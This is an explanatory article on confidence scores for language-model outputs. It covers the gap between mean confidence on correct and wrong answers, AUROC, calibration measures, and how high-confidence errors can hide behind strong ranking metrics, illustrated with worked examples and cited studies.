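# The Confidence Gap Between Correct and Wrong Predictions, and the High-Confidence Errors That AUROC Can Hide

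## What does it mean to accept an answer because the model is confident?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a computer system attaches to an answer, meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. Software built on machine-learning models often uses answers with high scores directly and passes the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea, then about sixty years old, to deep neural networks, the family of models that includes today's language models. Selective prediction works only to the extent that wrong answers get lower scores than correct ones. One measure of this is the confidence gap, the mean confidence on correct answers minus the mean confidence on wrong answers. Another is AUROC, the probability that a randomly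 drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

A company might use a language model to sort customer messages. The model gives each message a label, such as "refund", "order tracking" or "complaint", along with a confidence. If the confidence is 0.9 or above, the software acts alone and opens a refund or sends a tracking link. If it is below 0.9, the message goes to an employee. The 0.9 cutoff is called the acceptance threshold, and handing a message to an employee is called escalation. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, has a similar product that adds a predicted intent, language and sentiment to each new support ticket, with a confidence field for every prediction.

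Now suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a parcel that arrived last week. The model labels the message "order tracking" with confidence 0.94. The software sends her a tracking link, and no employee reads the message. This is a false acceptance, a wrong answer that the software accepts because its confidence is above the threshold in use. For the same reason, it is also a high-confidence error. The company may not learn of it until she writes again.

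### Where the number comes from

A language model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, in its answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that none of these is the probability that the whole answer is correct, so a confidence score has to be constructed. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods: ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among repeated answers, and four ask the model for its confidence. Another option is to train a separate scorer.

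Token probabilities are easiest to use when the model chooses from a short list. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D at the answer position, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the largest as the confidence. For free text, they average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which is a weaker signal because it partly measures how fluent the wording is. Token probabilities can also be unavailable. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through online interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

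Asking a model to write a percentage next to its answer works with any model and takes little extra computation, but the percentages can cluster near 100. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under this scoring, answering earns more on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a real 90% chance of being right.

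Those models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the result does not hold for every larger model. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the percentages Claude Opus 5 stated matched its accuracy more closely than Jev's built-in scores matched Jev's accuracy. Jev is a commercial "decision model" that picks from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each label and a confidence score instead of text.

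To measure agreement, the company puts the same message to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling. If seven out of ten runs return "refund", the confidence is 0.7, and a threshold of 0.9 would require at least nine matching answers. The compute adds up, particularly for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before each answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that averaging agreement and stated confidence over two samples separated correct from wrong answers better than either signal alone did with eight. But agreement only measures whether the model repeats itself, so a model that misreads the double-charge message in the same way ten times gets a confidence of 1.0.

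A trained scorer learns from past answers whose correctness is known. Alves and Vermeersch fitted one to about 75,000 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters. The scorer reads the model's internal state at the last token, a list of 2,304 numbers, and computes

confidence = σ(w · z + b)

where z is that list after standardisation, w holds one learned weight per number, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scorer of the same form. For closed models, whose internal states are out of reach, Alves and Vermeersch trained alternatives that read only the text of the question, its context and the answer.

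### The four outcomes

Judging any of these scores requires a set of answers labelled correct or wrong. This is fairly easy to arrange for customer messages. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting support tickets with its Claude models, starts from a sample of old tickets and compares the predicted intent of each with the actual one. Splitting the answers by label gives two distributions of confidence, one for the correct answers and one for the wrong ones. In practice these distributions overlap, so no confidence threshold separates all the correct answers from all the wrong ones.

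The labels may also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues had people recheck 200 automatic grades. They agreed with 195, and in the other five cases the grader had marked a correct mathematical answer as wrong because of its formatting. If the model gives such an answer with high confidence, it is counted as a high-confidence error. When a test finds only a few of these errors, each one is worth reading.

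A threshold splits both distributions in two, making four groups. The counts below are Alves and Vermeersch's results for their trained scorer, scaled to 1,000 answers. Nearly all the questions were simple ones, with the answer contained in a given passage.

| | Accepted | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 590 | 216 | 806 |
| Wrong | 31 | 163 | 194 |
| Total | 621 | 379 | 1,000 |

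Three figures follow from the table:

- Coverage is the share of all answers that the threshold accepts: 621 / 1,000, or 62%.
- The false acceptance rate is accepted wrong answers divided by all wrong answers: 31 / 194, or 16%.
- The error rate among accepted answers is accepted wrong answers divided by all accepted answers: 31 / 621, or 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it selective risk.

Both error rates count the same 31 wrong answers but divide them by different totals. The threshold stops 84% of the model's mistakes, but a company that hears "5%" may think it stops 95%. The false acceptance rate measures the share of mistakes that the threshold misses, and the error rate among accepted answers measures how often customers receive a wrong answer when nobody checks.

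The error rate among accepted answers can also change while the false acceptance rate stays about the same. Alves and Vermeersch kept the threshold at 0.5 and applied the scorer to six question sets from outside its training data. The model got 65% of these questions right, down from 81%, and the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. But the false acceptance rate, calculated from their rounded figures, stayed at roughly one in six. The threshold rejected about the same share of wrong answers as before, but the model gave more wrong answers and fewer correct answers were accepted, so errors made up a larger share of the accepted answers.

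Coverage is a baseline for the false acceptance rate. In one of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, labeling empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev assigned a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the items, and 62% of those labels were wrong. Per 1,000 items, about 481 of the 629 wrong labels were accepted, a false acceptance rate of 76%. Accepting a random 78% of the items would have let through about 78% of the wrong labels, so the threshold was barely better than chance at keeping them out.

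A low error rate can likewise mean little when coverage is small. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and sends every case with confidence below 0.90 to human review. It accepted only 33 of 270 test cases (12% coverage), and all 33 answers were correct. With so few accepted cases, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 89% to 100%, so the true error rate could still be one in ten.

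The same threshold can mean different things in different systems. The 5% error rate in the table comes from a threshold of 0.53, well below 0.9, because that scorer's numbers were too low. Ibrahim and Zaki applied a cut-off of 0.9 to the stated confidence of many current models across 15 tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the median coverage was 19% and the median accuracy of the accepted labels was 95%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the medians were 86% and 64%. A company that switched between these models without changing its threshold would see large changes in how many labels it accepted and how accurate they were.

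### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can have poor calibration or poor discrimination, and the two problems need different remedies. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is correct, so 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are correct. If the message sorter were perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with confidence of at least 0.9 would keep the expected error rate among them at or below 10%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

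*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a simple example of calibration without discrimination. A model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but because every answer has the same score, a threshold either accepts them all (at 0.5, for example) or rejects them all (at 0.9), and can't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

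Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that the reverse also happens. Suppose every correct answer gets a confidence of 0.3 and every wrong one gets 0.2. These numbers are badly off as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.25 accepts all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the absolute difference between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

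The model that always gives 0.6 fills only one bin, and its ECE is zero. Real scores can come close to this. When Alves and Vermeersch had their model state its own confidence, the ECE was 0.07, much better than the trained scorer's 0.22. But the stated confidence took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and these clustered near the overall share of correct answers. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, the trained scorer reached 62% coverage and average token probability reached 15%, while no threshold on the stated confidence met the target.

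Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern on 842 questions. Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement across ten samples (ECE of 0.037 versus 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how well a score separates answers into groups with different accuracy.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Alves and Vermeersch passed the trained scorer's output through a fitted S-shaped curve (Platt scaling), and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006. Because the curve always rises, it left the order of the answers unchanged and could not have fixed a score that ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

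When a model's confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones well, a company that filters out wrong answers by confidence also loses correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. In the message-sorting case, employees would have to review those labels even though they were already correct.

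Agents with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records, where a policy decides which finished audits to accept and which to escalate to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For agent and clinicians together to reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The 0.3-point difference in accuracy cannot explain that gap, which probably arose because Sonnet 5's wrong audits were easier to pick out.

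## How is the confidence gap defined and calculated?

If C is the confidence of an answer, and E[C | correct] and E[C | wrong] are its means over the correct and the wrong answers, the confidence gap is

gap = E[C | correct] − E[C | wrong]

The gap ranges from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 only if every correct answer has confidence 1 and every wrong answer has confidence 0. It is negative if the model is, on average, more confident when it is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six language models judge the age of a writer, found this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o.

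Suppose a model gives ten answers, and seven of them are correct.

| | Confidence | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.90, 0.82 | 0.89 |

The gap is 0.93 − 0.89 = 0.04.

We can also calculate the gap by subtracting the share of wrong answers accepted from the share of correct answers accepted at each threshold from 0 to 1, then averaging the differences. A threshold of 0.9, for example, accepts six of the seven correct answers (86%) and two of the three wrong ones (67%), a difference of 19 percentage points. The average over all thresholds is again 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, prove that the two calculations always agree. The average is small in this example mainly because every threshold below 0.82 accepts all the answers,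 so the difference is zero over most of the scale. Between 0.82 and 0.99, where all the scores lie, the difference averages 24 points.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) uses the phrase "confidence gap" differently, to mean overconfidence, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its actual correctness. The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the ten answers this is 0.918 − 0.7 = 0.218, more than five times the 0.04 gap between correct and wrong answers. Subtracting 0.218 from every score would remove the overconfidence on average but leave the gap between correct and wrong answers at 0.04. A report that a model's "confidence gap" shrank could therefore be good or bad news, depending on which quantity it refers to.

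### The standard error

A gap measured on a sample of answers will differ somewhat from the gap on all the answers the model could give. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of confidence in the two groups. In the example s₁ is 0.049 and s₀ is 0.066, so the standard error is 0.042. This is slightly larger than the gap itself, and ten answers can't rule out a true gap of zero. The three wrong answers account for about 80% of the squared standard error.

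This imbalance gets worse as models get better. If both groups have the same standard deviation s, the formula simplifies to

SE = s / √(N p(1 − p))

where N is the number of answers and p is the accuracy. The product p(1 − p) is largest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. With 1,000 answers and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error changes as follows:

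| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.011 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.032 |

At 99% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.06 on either side of the measured gap, and ten wrong answers are too few to make that interval reliable. If just one of them had a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.50, the gap would fall by 0.05. Matching the precision in the first row would take about 25,000 answers. A test set of 1,000 questions can therefore be large enough to measure a model's accuracy well but too small to measure its gap.

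### Earlier names for the same measure

Statisticians and psychologists have used this difference for decades, mostly to judge forecasts. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) studied people who state the probability of an event, such as rain, and compared their mean forecast when the event happened with their mean forecast when it did not. Yates called the covariance between forecast and outcome, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, "the heart of forecasting skill". This covariance equals the difference in mean forecasts multiplied by a factor that depends only on how common the event is.

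The usual name for the gap in this tradition is "slope". If we plot forecasts against outcomes, with 0 for no event and 1 for an event, the best-fitting line passes through the two group means, so its slope is the difference between them. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) brought Yates's method to medical judgment, using the terms bias, slope and scatter, and applied it to prognoses from physicians, patients and the people who make decisions for patients.

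In 2009 the statistician Tue Tjur proposed the same difference as a measure of fit for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. He called it the coefficient of discrimination. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, computes it for a model of whether 753 married women were in the labor force. It fits the model, saves the predicted probabilities, and uses a t-test to compare them between women who were in the labor force and women who were not. The same t-test works for a language model's confidence. If it allows for unequal variances, it also gives the standard error above.

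In medicine, the measure became known as the discrimination slope, which is the mean predicted risk among patients who have or develop a disease minus the mean among those who don't. Pencina and colleagues used it to decide whether a new blood test or other marker improves a risk model. Their measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), is the slope of the model with the marker minus the slope of the model without it. They wanted to supplement AUROC because it often barely increases when a useful marker is added to a model that is already good.

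In their example, a model predicts heart disease over ten years in 3,264 people, 183 of whom developed it. Adding HDL cholesterol to the model raised the mean predicted risk for these 183 people from 0.120 to 0.128, while the mean for everyone else stayed at about 0.057. The IDI was 0.009, which was statistically significant (p = 0.008). AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not (p = 0.092).

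That p-value may be too small. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, ran simulations in which the usual standard error of the IDI was often too small, so the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. They generally recommend the percentile bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the measure each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

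In this earlier work, the two groups are events and non-events, such as people with and without heart disease. For a language model, they are its correct and wrong answers. The calculation is the same, but comparing models is harder. Whether a person develops heart disease does not depend on the risk model, so researchers can compare two risk models person by person, and the paired formula for the standard error of the IDI relies on this. Two language models get different questions wrong, so the difference between their gaps partly reflects which questions are in each group, and the paired formula no longer applies. It still applies to two confidence scores for the same answers, such as stated confidence and agreement across samples.

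### Why a small gap can be honest

Yates's covariance formula also connects the gap to calibration. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean confidence on correct and wrong answers. The mean of C × Y is p·m₁, because wrong answers contribute zero. The mean of C is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

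Cov(C, Y) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Dividing by p(1 − p) gives

gap = Cov(C, Y) / [p(1 − p)]

In the ten-answer example, the covariance is 0.0084 and p(1 − p) is 0.21, which gives 0.04 again.

Now suppose the score is perfectly calibrated, so that a share c of the answers with confidence c is correct. The mean of C × Y then equals the mean of C², and the mean of C equals p. The covariance becomes the mean of C² minus p², which is the variance of C. So for a calibrated score,

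gap = Var(C) / [p(1 − p)]

The accuracy and standard deviation of a calibrated confidence score determine the gap. If a calibrated model has 90% accuracy and its confidence has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is 0.05² / (0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.03. Mean confidence is 0.903 on correct answers and 0.875 on wrong ones. The high mean on wrong answers doesn't indicate overconfidence here, because each score matches how often answers with that score are correct. The scores contain little information about which answers are wrong. A calibrated gap of 0.5 at the same accuracy would require a standard deviation of 0.21, and the model would have to give some answers a confidence far below 0.9.

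For a calibrated score the gap also equals a better-known measure, the Brier skill score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, (C − Y)², so lower is better. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has a Brier score of p(1 − p). The skill score measures the improvement over this baseline:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

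It is 0 for the baseline and 1 for a perfect score. Yates split the Brier score into four terms, which Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, restates in modern notation:

Brier score = Var(C) + p(1 − p) − 2 Cov(C, Y) + (mean of C − p)²

When confidence is calibrated, the last term is zero and the covariance equals Var(C). This leaves p(1 − p) − Var(C), so the skill score is Var(C) / [p(1 − p)], which equals the gap.

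*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women. The model's probabilities were too low on average. Recalibrating it with a method similar to Platt scaling raised the discrimination slope from 0.509 to 0.525 and the Brier skill score from 0.469 to 0.526. AUROC stayed at 0.911 because the recalibration did not change the order of the patients.

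### Widening the gap without new information

Without calibration, the gap and the Brier skill score can differ, which leads to the main criticism of the gap. In *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014), Hilden and Gerds argue that the IDI and a related index can make poorly calibrated models look better. In one simulation, without adding any measured information, they produced a model that scored better on these measures than the model that had generated the data. The generating model is by definition the best possible one. They write that AUROC and the Brier score do not allow this kind of inflation.

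In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 500 with a confidence of 0.9 and 500 with a confidence of 0.7. The score is perfectly calibrated, so 450 answers in the first group are correct and 350 in the second. Someone then replaces every 0.9 with 1 and every 0.7 with 0.

| | Original scores (0.9 and 0.7) | Stretched scores (1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on correct answers | 0.81 | 0.56 |
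| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Confidence gap | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Stretching the score makes the gap five times as wide but adds no information about which answers are correct. Answers that are correct 70% of the time now get a confidence of 0. The stretched score's Brier score is much worse than the 0.16 that a constant confidence of 0.8 would get.

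Rearranging Yates's formula shows why the gap misses this:

gap = ½ × [Brier skill score + (Var(C) + (mean of C − p)²) / (p(1 − p))]

The Brier skill score penalizes spread in the predictions and bias in their mean. The second term adds the same penalty back, so the gap penalizes neither. This formula also gives Tjur's result, which Statistical Horizons mentions, that his coefficient is the average of two other measures of fit. In logistic regression, the mean prediction equals the event rate, so the bias term is zero and the two measures are the Brier skill score and Var(C) / [p(1 − p)].

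Van Calster and colleagues classify the discrimination slope as "improper" and advise against it. A measure is proper if, in expectation, no wrong set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. In the example above, the true probabilities have a gap of 0.06, while a badly wrong set has a gap of 0.31.

Defenders of the measure agree that it needs calibrated scores. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) titled their reply to Hilden and Gerds *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. According to Enserro and Miller's summary, Leening and colleagues argued that the example from Hilden and Gerds doesn't apply because maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a risk model, automatically makes the mean prediction match the event rate.

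This defense is not very convincing for language models. The percentage a model writes next to its answer is not fitted to its record of correct and wrong answers. Even the trained scorer of Alves and Vermeersch gave numbers that were too low before they recalibrated it. It is also not enough for the mean confidence to equal the accuracy. If we change the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 to 1 and 0.6, the mean still matches the accuracy of 0.8, but the gap doubles to 0.125 and the Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.16, no better than a constant confidence of 0.8.

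Pencina and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that the discrimination slope depends on calibration. They suggested multiplying every probability by the observed event rate divided by the mean prediction, which they expected to reduce the problem substantially in many cases. This corrects the mean of the scores but not their spread. For the stretched scores of 1 and 0, the factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, which would turn a confidence of 1 into 1.6 and widen the gap to 0.5.

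Pencina, Fine and D'Agostino (2016) give a better answer in *Discrimination slope and integrated discrimination improvement*. They show that a simple recalibration makes the slope equal to a rescaled Brier score, which is a proper measure. They also warn that correcting the mean and the overall spread does not remove every kind of miscalibration. In the invented example, recalibration works completely, mapping 1 back to 0.9 and 0 back to 0.7, and the gap returns to 0.06.

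I would therefore be wary of ranking models by a gap computed from raw scores. After good recalibration, ideally fitted on separate answers, the gap as a single number adds little to the Brier skill score. But it is easier to interpret, because it is the mean confidence on correct predictions minus the mean confidence on wrong ones.

### The standardized gap

A gap of 0.04 can mean good separation if the scores within each group are close together, or almost none if they are widely spread. The standardized gap takes this into account:

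standardized gap = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where s is the common standard deviation of confidence within the two groups. For the ten answers, s is 0.053 and the standardized gap is 0.75. With the same gap of 0.04, a common standard deviation of 0.02 would give a standardized gap of 2, and one of 0.20 would give 0.2.

If confidence follows a normal distribution in both groups, with the same standard deviation, the standardized gap determines AUROC:

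AUROC = Φ(standardized gap / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, use an approximation of this kind for genetic risk scores. Standardized gaps of 2 and 0.2 correspond to AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.56. For the ten answers the formula gives 0.70. Counting the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer directly gives 0.71. The close match is partly luck with so few answers, and the formula is less reliable when many scores pile up near 1.

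Linearly rescaling the scores does not change the standardized gap, because it multiplies the difference in means and the standard deviation by the same number. In the example with 1,000 answers, the gap is 0.65 whether the two scores are 0.9 and 0.7 or 1 and 0. A threshold set for the old scores would still need to change.

The distinction between the plain gap and the standardized gap matters for models that state nearly the same confidence every time. A small standard deviation limits the plain gap but not the correlation between confidence and correctness. In the example from Luo and colleagues, with 0.3 for every correct answer and 0.2 for every wrong one, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 and the gap is only 0.10, but the correlation is perfect. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a mean of 88 out of 100 and a standard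 deviation of only 5.2, and argues that scores so close to constant cannot correlate strongly with correctness. That conclusion does not follow from the small standard deviation alone. Whether a narrow range of scores is useless depends on how much the scores for correct and wrong answers overlap, which the standardized gap measures but the plain gap does not.

But the standardized gap doesn't show where on the confidence scale the answers lie. A model whose wrong answers average 0.95 can have the same standardized gap as one whose wrong answers average 0.25, so the mean confidences of correct and wrong answers are worth reporting too.

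## How can a high AUROC, or a wide gap, hide high-confidence errors?

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each acceptance threshold, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) plots the share of correct answers accepted on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers accepted, called the false acceptance rate, on the horizontal axis.

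Take the ten answers from the previous section, seven correct and three wrong. Lowering the threshold from one score to the next gives these points:

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.99 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.97 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.90 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.85 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.82 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

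The curve joins the points with straight lines, from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each correct answer moves it up by 1/7 and each wrong answer moves it right by 1/3. Two correct answers and one wrong answer tie at 0.95, so the curve moves up and to the right in one diagonal line. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, recommends the diagonal because tied scores have no natural order.

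If every correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, the curve would run up the left edge and then along the top, and the area under it would be 1. A score unrelated to correctness gives a diagonal line and an area of 0.5. An area below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

We can get the same area by counting pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence and as one half if the two tie, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). Two correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.95 and two tie with it, which gives 3 out of 7. The wrong answer at 0.90 gives 5 out of 7, and the one at 0.82 gives 7 out of 7. The total is 15 out of 21, so AUROC is 0.714. Each wrong answer corresponds to a strip of the area that is 1/3 wide, with average heights of 3/7, 5/7 and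 7/7.

AUROC is therefore also the average height of the ROC curve. Hand describes this, in other terms, as the average share of correct answers accepted when every false acceptance rate from 0% to 100% counts equally. A company that wants to accept at most 1% of its model's mistakes would use only thresholds in the leftmost hundredth of the curve, but the other 99% of the curve still counts toward the AUROC.

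### The case for AUROC

AUROC requires no choice of threshold, so two researchers with the same scores get the same number. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which matters because many confidence scores are not true probabilities. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for this reason when they compared stated confidence with agreement between samples. Stated percentages are often on the wrong scale, and agreement is coarse, since two samples can only give 0.5 or 1. A calibration measure such as ECE would penalize both signals for their scale, even if they ranked the answers well.

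Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, show how much we could miss by measuring only calibration. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen answer's letter as the confidence. The probabilities were generally too high, and more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, p = 0.47). But more accurate models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83). GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the 14, had an average AUROC of 0.855.

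AUROC is also less sensitive to a model's accuracy than the error rate among accepted answers is. If a model gets more questions wrong but the distribution of its confidence scores stays the same for both correct and wrong answers, AUROC does not change.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which studies confidence in models that answer questions about images, uses both ranking and calibration to choose among versions of a confidence estimator. It scores each version by 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). AUROC gets the larger weight because reliable ranking is the main practical requirement. Calibration is included because a badly miscalibrated score can't be read as a probability, even if it ranks answers well.

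### When all the scores are high

Suppose a model gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98. Each correct answer outranks each wrong one, so AUROC is 1, the best possible value. But if we accept all answers with confidence above 0.9, we accept every error.

AUROC stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. If we replace each confidence c with 0.9 + 0.1c, all the scores land between 0.9 and 1. AUROC doesn't change, but every prediction now passes a threshold of 0.9.

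The confidence gap does shrink, to a tenth of its former size, and is only 0.01 in the example with 0.99 and 0.98. Such a small gap is a warning that the scores of correct and wrong answers are close together, but it doesn't show that those scores are high.

The company can fix this problem if it has some labelled answers, since a threshold of 0.985 would separate the two groups perfectly. Plaut and colleagues similarly let models abstain, with one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. They could not get the threshold from AUROC, so they chose it using 20 labelled questions, and scores improved substantially over models that always answered.

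### When errors are at the top of the ranking

Moving the threshold does not help if some wrong answers have higher confidence than the correct ones. Two invented systems, A and B, each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 810 correct at 0.95 | 10 wrong at 0.99 |
| Middle | 100 wrong at 0.80 | 900 correct at 0.95 |
| Lowest confidence | 90 correct at 0.60 | 90 wrong at 0.60 |

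Each system has 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In System A, 810 correct answers outrank all 100 wrong ones, so 81,000 pairs are in the right order. In System B, all 900 correct answers outrank 90 of the wrong ones, which also gives 81,000. Both systems therefore have an AUROC of 81,000 / 90,000 = 0.90.

With a threshold of 0.9, they behave differently:

| At a threshold of 0.9 | System A | System B |
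|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 810 | 910 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 10 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 0% | 1.1% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 10% |
| Correct answers escalated | 90 | 0 |

Raising the threshold makes System B worse. At 0.97 it accepts only ten answers, and all ten are wrong. No threshold can remove these errors without also removing every correct answer.

The ROC curves show how two such different systems can have the same AUROC. System A's curve rises along the left edge to 90%, runs flat to the right edge, and then rises to 100%. System B's curve runs along the bottom until the system has accepted 10% of the wrong answers, then rises straight to the top and stays there. The curves cross at the point where each system has accepted 10% of the wrong answers and 90% of the correct ones. To the left of this point, System A's curve is 90 percentage points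 higher over a tenth of the axis. To the right, System B's curve is 10 points higher over nine tenths of it. The area between the curves is 0.09 on each side, so the two AUROCs are equal.

System B can be the better choice, depending on how many answers the company wants to accept. If the company accepts 81% of all answers, it gets no errors from System A and ten from System B. At 91%, it has to accept System A's 100 wrong answers at 0.80, but still gets only ten errors from System B. Which system is cheaper to run depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with a review.

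Crossing curves are probably common. Hand points out that researchers often compare classifiers that perform similarly, such as slightly improved versions of the same one, and that similar curves are likely to cross. Hand also cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, in which a single classifier was best at every point of the curve on only one of ten datasets.

A simple bound shows how much a high AUROC can hide. If a threshold accepts a share r of the correct answers and a share q of the wrong ones, the highest AUROC the system can have is

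maximum AUROC = 1 − q(1 − r)

For r = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is 0.95. With 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, the threshold would accept 810 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, an error rate of 5.8% among accepted answers. So a system with an AUROC of 0.95 can accept half of its wrong answers, even when the threshold escalates a tenth of the correct ones.

### The wider gap can belong to the system with high-confidence errors

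In System A, the mean confidence is 0.915 on correct answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, a gap of 0.115. In System B, the means are 0.95 and 0.639, a gap of 0.311. Someone choosing by the gap would pick System B, the one with errors at 0.99 confidence.

As the previous section explained, the gap is the average, over all thresholds, of the difference between the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. At a threshold of 0.9, this difference is 90 points for both systems (90% − 0% for System A and 100% − 10% for System B). But it stays at 90 points for every threshold between 0.60 and 0.95 in System B, and only between 0.80 and 0.95 in System A. System B's gap is wider mainly because 90 of its wrong answers have a confidence of 0.60, far below any threshold the company is considering. Its ten errors at 0.99 barely affect the gap, which would only rise from 0.311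 to 0.35 if they were at 0.60 too.

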